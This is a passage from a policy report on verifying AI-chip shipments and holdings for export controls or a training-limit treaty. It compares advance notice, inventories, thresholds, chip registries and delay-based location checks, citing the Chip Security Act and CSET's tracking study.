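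A list also lets inspectors check a sample. If they choose 100 of the 65,000 serial numbers at random and ask to see those accelerators, they have a 71% chance of choosing at least one of the missing 800. With 300 numbers, the chance is 98%. Without a list, they would have to count every accelerator in the building, because a missing accelerator can't turn up in a sample of those that are present. All of this assumes that the serial numbers are on genuine accelerators, not replicas.

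A list of serial numbers reveals much more than a total does. It shows which chip models the site uses, and anyone who has the maker's sales records can also find out when the owner bought the chips and from whom.

If a maker numbers its chips in order, a few serial numbers also reveal its output. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. If someone sees *k* numbers at random and the highest is *m*, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. A competitor that saw 99 serial numbers, the highest being 990,000, would estimate that its rival had made about a million chips. Makers could prevent this by assigning the numbers at random.

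The site could also keep the list and send the office only totals. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers on the premises and take away only the 800 that were missing. The rule could require a cryptographic commitment to the list after every delivery, to keep the owner from rewriting it before the inspectors came. But the office could no longer search for the same serial number at two sites.

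The nuclear example gives little support to the idea that totals make shipment reports unnecessary, because the receipts and shipments in a nuclear balance come from reports that list every batch. The NRC requires each entry to have a date and, as appropriate, a shipper and a recipient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that detectors at a border can pick up radioactive material but not AI chips, so chip accounts would lack a backstop that nuclear accounts have.

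### Why researchers often prefer inventories

Much of the recent literature on verifying AI agreements focuses more on what data centers hold or do than on deliveries, partly because governments could start monitoring data centers soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech approach in which countries declare their data centers, count the chips in them and maintain a registry, while inspectors check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart think a registry would take less than a year to set up, given the political will.

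The supply chain is also hard to follow. A few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that tracing every chip through its paperwork is not feasible. They also note that American export filings record how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many its site holds now. Data centers with Validated End User status, a special American authorisation, already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend that duty to others.

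*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about what people do with the chips. The first task in its framework is to check the declared uses of large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months, and the second is to find undeclared uses in known and hidden data centers. Limiting the checks to this scale would leave small users alone and put less confidential information at risk. A delivery notice would add little to the first task, since it can't show what a chip computes after it arrives.

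*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a census of existing data-center chips, based partly on chipmakers' records. The threshold for registration could be low, because a registry costs little to run and would make it easier to extend oversight later if small clusters turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

Belfield would check the proposed chip registry through random audits. A data center that can train a frontier model needs so many chips that auditors would probably find evidence of diversion without examining every chip or seller.

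These are good reasons to start with inventories, but inventories aren't sufficient because they cover only declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could find most undeclared data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips from the factory works better than searching for undeclared data centers.

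Other researchers put more weight on transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a central database that records every change of owner or location. Customs officers would inspect shipments and seize undeclared hardware. The paper also warns that such a system could become symbolic without regular checks. None of these researchers seems to have compared inventory declarations directly with advance notice, so the preference for inventories does not show that notice would work less well.

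### Notice only above a limit

Another option is to apply the full 14-day notice rule only to recipients that acquire more than a set amount of computing power. Buyers could evade this by splitting their purchases among several recipients that each stay below the threshold.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 H100s, and a laboratory orders 2,400 from six distributors. Each distributor delivers 400, and the deliveries are two weeks apart.

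| Delivery | H100s received so far | Notice if each delivery counts alone | Notice if deliveries are added together |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 2 March | 400 | No | No |
| 16 March | 800 | No | No |
| 30 March | 1,200 | No | Yes, by 16 March |
| 13 April | 1,600 | No | Yes, by 30 March |
| 27 April | 2,000 | No | Yes, by 13 April |
| 11 May | 2,400 | No | Yes, by 27 April |

If each delivery counts alone, the office never receives a notice. By 11 May the laboratory has enough chips to finish, in about five days, the training run that the MIRI draft treaty forbids. With the clause that adds deliveries together, the first notice arrives by 16 March, with two-thirds of the chips still to come. But a laboratory that stopped at 800 chips would stay below the limit and could finish the same run in about 15 days. A limit of 1,000 H100s is therefore much too high for that treaty, even with the clause.

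The third distributor also has to know about the first two distributors' shipments. The American version of the nuclear rule, in eCFR's *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, requires each licence holder to add up only the shipments it expects to make itself to one country within 90 days. If a chip rule copied this, each of the six distributors would count only its own 400 H100s, and the office would again receive no notices.

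The 90-day period would also let buyers spread out their orders, as it does for plutonium, so a chip rule should add up everything the recipient still holds.

BIS tried to account for buyers who use several sellers in the Diffusion Rule's exception for small buyers. According to BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the yearly limit covered purchases from all exporters and applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a firm could not get a new allowance by setting up a subsidiary. The buyer had to certify that it had not reached the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it used up its allowance.

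The same exception required advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, or about 202 H100s. But this threshold applied to each shipment separately, so a buyer could have ordered 200 H100s eight times, 1,600 in total, without BIS receiving any advance notice. BIS would have received eight certificates, but each could have arrived a month after the chips left.

A safer method is for the office to keep the running total itself, which requires a record of every small delivery. Senders would file 10,000 notices for bulk consignments and 202,000 short records for everything else, so the number of filings would not fall. But each short record would take about three minutes instead of half an hour, and could arrive after delivery. Senders would spend about 15,000 hours a year on all of these filings, compared with 106,000 for full notices.

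The larger saving would come from shorter waits, because small buyers could get servers from stock within days. This would avoid most of the estimated $143 million a year that the 14-day rule costs by tying up money. The main weakness is that buyers can create new identities. If six shell companies with no visible common owner each order 400 H100s for the same building, the office would need to add up deliveries by address as well as by company.

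### Exempting trusted recipients

A rule could also exempt deliveries to approved recipients if they report what they hold, perhaps twice a year. Under the American rule of November 2026, BIS similarly waives the licence for recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier files reports.

Letting the largest buyers report totals would spare them from disclosing orders in advance. It would not reduce the paperwork much, because a few companies buy most of the chips in large consignments. If the five largest American cloud companies accounted for 60% of bulk consignments and repairs, exempting them would remove about 37,000 of the 212,000 notices, or 18%. It would also remove advance notice for more than half of the world's new accelerators. These companies are among the few that could do the largest training runs, so they are the last companies a treaty limiting training should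 exempt. China would be unlikely to accept an exemption for American cloud companies unless its own companies got one too.

American nuclear rules offer a better basis for trust. Under the eCFR, a domestic shipment needs advance notice only if it is going to a plant that is not on the Eligible Facilities List, which covers plants the United States has made available for IAEA inspection. Small samples are exempt. A chip agreement could likewise exempt deliveries to monitored data centers, whoever owned them, because inspectors could count the chips after they arrived. Distributors and server makers should not qualify, because they send chips on to someone else.

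Even then, no one would notice that an exempt delivery had never arrived until the next count. If 3,600 accelerators disappeared in January on the way to a monitored data center, and the seller and the owner both left them out of their records, the June count would not reveal the loss either, because it would match those records.

### Notice at one point in the supply chain

Companies could give notice once in each accelerator's life, either when it leaves final assembly or when it reaches a data center. Very few notices would be needed at final assembly. Bulk deliveries would need 3,000 a year, and the remaining 1.2 million accelerators would need another 2,400 if the factories sent them to distributors in lots of 500.

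This design could start quickly because few companies are at the start of the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

But a notice from the factory doesn't cover resale to a second buyer. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the servers went to China after an ordinary sale, so the factory's notice would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed the diversion. If data centers instead report only what they receive, and 400 accelerators never arrive, nobody will notice the missing report because nobody was expecting one.

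The office could collect totals at both points and subtract arrivals from production. This works badly for small losses, because many chips are always in transit. If accelerators take six weeks on average to get from the factory to a data center, about 1.4 million are in transit at any time. If bad weather or a busy port adds a day to the average, the gap between the two totals grows by about 33,000 accelerators, or nine large consignments. Serial numbers would solve this, but the office would then be tracking individual chips again.

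### How the designs compare

The table leaves out the recipients' confirmations and assumes a 14-day notice period wherever a design includes notice.

| Design | Filings a year | Warning before delivery | What a discrepancy proves | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice per consignment | 212,000 | 14 days | A particular delivery went wrong, or somebody misreported it | Each buyer's orders, in advance |
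| Quarterly forecast | 8,000 for regular trade, 308,000 with single servers | Up to three months, but no date | Often only that plans changed | Each buyer's orders, months ahead |
| Periodic total | 12,000 monthly or 1,000 yearly | None | An error or a loss somewhere in the period | The size of each business, afterwards |
| Notice above a limit, with deliveries added together | 10,000 notices and 202,000 short records | 14 days for large buyers, none for small ones | The same as notice per consignment, but later for small buyers | Large buyers' orders in advance, small buyers' afterwards |
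| Exemption for the five largest cloud companies | 175,000 notices and 10 reports | 14 days, but none for exempt companies | A bad delivery, or a wrong inventory at an exempt company | Other buyers' orders in advance, exempt companies' holdings afterwards |
| Notice at final assembly only | 5,400 | 14 days for the first delivery, none for resales | Goods went missing before the first recipient | The factories' customers, in advance |

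Totals are well suited to enforcing a national quota, and combined with regular counts they can show whether a data center still has the chips it received. They can also show roughly how many chips a cheater could be hiding at most. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from production and ownership figures that roughly a million chips may be unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper bound on the largest hidden data center. Official totals for production and inventories could make that bound much more precise without advance notice of any shipment.

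An inspector can't use a total, however accurate, to visit a loading dock on the right day, and an official can't use it to question a buyer before the racks leave. For a single server, neither check is usually worth the trouble, and a short record that software adds to the buyer's total is enough. Coarser reporting would therefore mostly work for small orders and repairs, which account for 95% of the notices, but not for the 10,000 bulk consignments, where one missed delivery could supply a forbidden training run.

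## Tracking the chips instead of the shipments

Thiodiglycol has no serial number, and a buyer can dilute it, pour it into another drum or turn it into ink. An AI chip has a serial number, remains a single object for its whole working life and can respond to electronic messages. An office could therefore try to track every chip instead of every shipment. If that worked well enough, there would be little need for advance notice.

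### A register of every chip

A chip registry is a database with one entry for each accelerator, much like a national register of cars. Each entry lists the chip's serial number, owner and location, and the seller or buyer updates it at each sale. Unlike a site inventory, which covers one building, a registry tracks chips as they move between buildings.

The idea goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, about enforcing rules on large training runs. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had been doing. Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so Shavit also wanted a directory of chip owners.

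A registry contains only what people enter in it. If a company in Johor sells 400 accelerators to a smuggler and doesn't update its entries, the registry will still show them in Johor. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested combining a central registry with a method that has each chip supply proof of its approximate location.

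### Measuring distance by delay

The method uses the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back.

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The server signs the message so that the chip can tell it is genuine.
2. The chip signs the random number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
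4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, is the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Light in a vacuum travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km in a millisecond, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, so the true distance is probably less than 1,000 km. A cautious office would still use 1,500 km, because radio links are faster than fibre.

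Suppose the server is in Singapore. An answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km, so it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. But it could be in Bangkok, Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City. An answer within 1 millisecond would reduce the limit to 150 km. Servers in other cities would each give another circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

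Even then, the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish between two data centers in the same industrial park, or to reliably tell Singapore from Johor, just across a narrow strait. The limit also grows by 300 km if the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign its answer and the office can't be sure of that.

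Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a cheat can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore. A delay only widens the area where the chip might be, which AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats as a reason for suspicion. Satellite positioning (GPS) is far more precise, but IAPS considers it easier to fake.

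The weak point is the secret key, because a smuggler who copied it before sending the chip to Shenzhen could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) therefore proposes recognising each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method identified up to 100% of GPUs correctly in small tests. That is promising, but an office would have to tell apart millions of GPUs of the same model, some of them held by people trying to pass one GPU off as another.

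### What "Tracking AI Chips" found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses these methods in detail. It is about enforcing American export controls, but much of it would also apply to a treaty.

Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the work in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the layout of the networks a chip connects to, or the delay of a ping, as in the Singapore example. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

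Only physical inspections and pings met all four conditions. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. For instance, an official on a video call could be looking at rows of convincing replicas.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two remaining methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The result is strong, but it depends on whether the simulated scenarios cover the tricks real smugglers would use.

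A likely reason is that each inspection costs money, while a ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running. Suppose a visit costs $5,000 and there are 2,000 buildings to check. Visiting each building once a year would cost $10 million, and visiting monthly would cost $120 million. A ping system could check the same buildings every day for little more than the cost of pinging them once a year.

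CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That now looks optimistic for a system that must cover millions of chips and survive deliberate attacks, but even a hundred times that amount would be less than the estimated yearly cost of advance notice.

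Pings alone can't settle a case, however. CSET expects them to make smuggling more expensive and give investigators leads, which it wants followed up with physical inspections. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that BIS could see which worked before making any compulsory. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chipmaker might not want to discover that a large customer was smuggling.

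CSET's recommendation most relevant to advance notice is that a single organisation should keep track of where every chip is meant to be, even after several sales, and report any chip that is somewhere else. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

A ping is of limited use unless officials know where the chip is supposed to be. An official who learns that a chip is within 150 km of Singapore can't tell whether it has been diverted without knowing whether it belongs in Johor or in Jakarta. For a chip that has just been sold, the intended location is the new recipient's address, which is also the most important part of an advance notice. A tracking system therefore has to collect much of the same information, and the question is whether to do so before or after the chip leaves.

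### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, which might include regular check-ins with a server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor.

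The committee's version allows more than one method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies about where their chips are, and location signals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says on-site audits would suit data centers that owners keep offline for security.

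The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year after passage to require a security mechanism for every advanced chip that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). By the same deadline, the department would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to study them and two more to impose them.

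Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move evidence before the auditors arrived. This is a fair criticism of audits, but it applies much less to pings, because a server can send one at any moment.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to the plan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of 4 December,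 the final text was not public.

Faisal describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which would let the Commerce Department comply without tracking chips' locations. If the deadlines in the committee's version survive and the law passes in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's own staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that tracking was possible, by his account. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

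On its own, the account is thin evidence, because Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm it. But Nvidia's later actions support it. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delay and data from the servers to judge whether chips are where they should be.

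It is hard to call this method infeasible when Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, is about to require it of customers, but it is fair to object that it is untested. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and the 100,000 GPUs running the software are about 0.5% of the world's 20 million accelerators. Their owners also presumably installed it willingly, so its performance on those chips is weak evidence of how well it would work against an owner trying to fool it.

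The Act would also leave out most of the chips that a treaty would need to cover. It applies to chips abroad, while most of the AI computing power sold in recent years has ended up in the United States. And it could not make Huawei put a tracking feature in chips built for Chinese buyers.

### What each method can reveal

Tracking and advance notice are good at finding different things. The table assumes that recipients confirm each delivery and that chips must respond to pings once they are running.

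| Situation | Advance notice | Location checks |
|---|---|---|
| A truckload disappears on the way | A missing confirmation within days | Nothing until the chips should be running |
| A buyer receives chips, runs them and later sends them abroad | Nothing | The chips stop answering or are too far away |
| Chips sit in crates at a warehouse | Their last declared address | No answer |
| An owner has chips from before the rule | Nothing until the chips move | An answer only if the owner installs the software |
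| A foreign company rents chips in the declared building | Nothing | The correct location |
| A delivery is due next month | Sender, recipient and quantity | Nothing |

Pings are most useful after chips have reached the declared buyer. Matching the two parties' reports would probably have missed the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the servers did reach the buyer. If the servers had run there long enough to answer pings, the office could have been alerted when they stopped responding. If the buyer had never switched them on, the office would have had to notice that their first response was overdue.

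This is hard to do without a delivery date. Suppose 50 racks leave a factory on 20 May, should arrive on 24 May and need four weeks to install, so the first reply to a ping is due around 21 June. If thieves take the truck on 21 May, an office that relies on pings alone has no sign of a problem for a month. If the office also has the advance notice and expects the buyer to confirm delivery, it can start asking questions in the last week of May.

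Chips can also go silent for many innocent reasons. If 1% of the world's accelerators are switched off, under repair or disconnected on a given day, 200,000 chips will fail to answer. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 19,000 a month. An official would have trouble telling each month's newly smuggled chips from the other silent ones. Notices would help by showing which chips are on a truck or on their way to a repair shop. This matters because BIS has few people to follow up leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained.

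*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for shipment to mainland China. No server can ping a chip in a crate. If a notice rule had covered those chips, officials would have been told about each consignment before it reached Hong Kong and would be told again before it left. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method, in which employees watch a production run and account for every sealed crate along the way. This is expensive and open to abuse.

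Owners could use software to add delay-based checks to some chips already in use, so these chips are a smaller problem than they first appear. Dorsey reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s without changing the hardware. Honest owners might add them if a treaty required it, but smugglers would not, and inspectors would still need a list of existing chips to know which ones had not responded.

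Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* points out that a location check, like a shipment record, can't show who is using a chip. Chips rented remotely can therefore pass every location check. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that remotely rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

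### Letting the registry write the notices

A registry could produce advance notices with very little extra work. Each entry would need two more fields, the chip's next address and its departure date.

Suppose a server maker plans to ship 3,600 accelerators on 20 May. On 6 May it reserves that number of chips for the buyer's address, and the registry turns the reservation into a single notice, which does not need the serial numbers yet. As workers load the racks on 20 May, a scanner adds the serial numbers and marks the chips as in transit. The buyer scans them on arrival, which confirms the delivery and updates their location. If nobody has scanned them within a few days of the expected arrival, the software sends the buyer a query. When the buyer switches the chips on, the first pings show whether they are near the reserved address.

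If each chip's registry entry changed once on departure and once on arrival, twelve million accelerators a year making three journeys each would require 72 million changes. That is about 200,000 a day, a fifth of the messages that Europe's customs system already handles for air cargo and mail. Most of the changes would arrive in files covering hundreds or thousands of chips. If a reservation took a clerk three minutes, senders would spend about 10,600 hours a year on the 212,000 notices, roughly the work of six people, instead of 106,000 hours.

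A registry can replace separate notices only if the law requires owners to enter the new address before the chips leave. If owners update it "at each sale", the address might arrive weeks after the chips have moved. The Chip Security Act does not seem to settle when the address is due. According to Rehman, the committee's version allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty.

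Companies would also need a reason to keep their entries correct. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If a chip could get this licence only when its registry entry was up to date, racks that had left the factory without notice would not run, and buyers would refuse them.

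But a system that can disable chips is a target for hackers and gives power to whoever controls it. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches", and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the Act as requiring one. A milder rule could deny warranty repairs to chips with missing entries, which would matter to a cloud company but probably not to a smuggler.

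An international registry would raise the secrecy problem again on a larger scale. A database of planned deliveries might list 380 bulk consignments at a time, while a full registry would hold the locations of 20 million chips. The United States and China would be reluctant to put that information in one place. Each could keep its own registry and send the international body only the notices and confirmations and a sealed copy of the rest, which inspectors could check during a visit. When a chip moved from one country to the other, the exporting country would remove the serial number from its registry and the importing country would add it to its own. The international body would need to see both changes.
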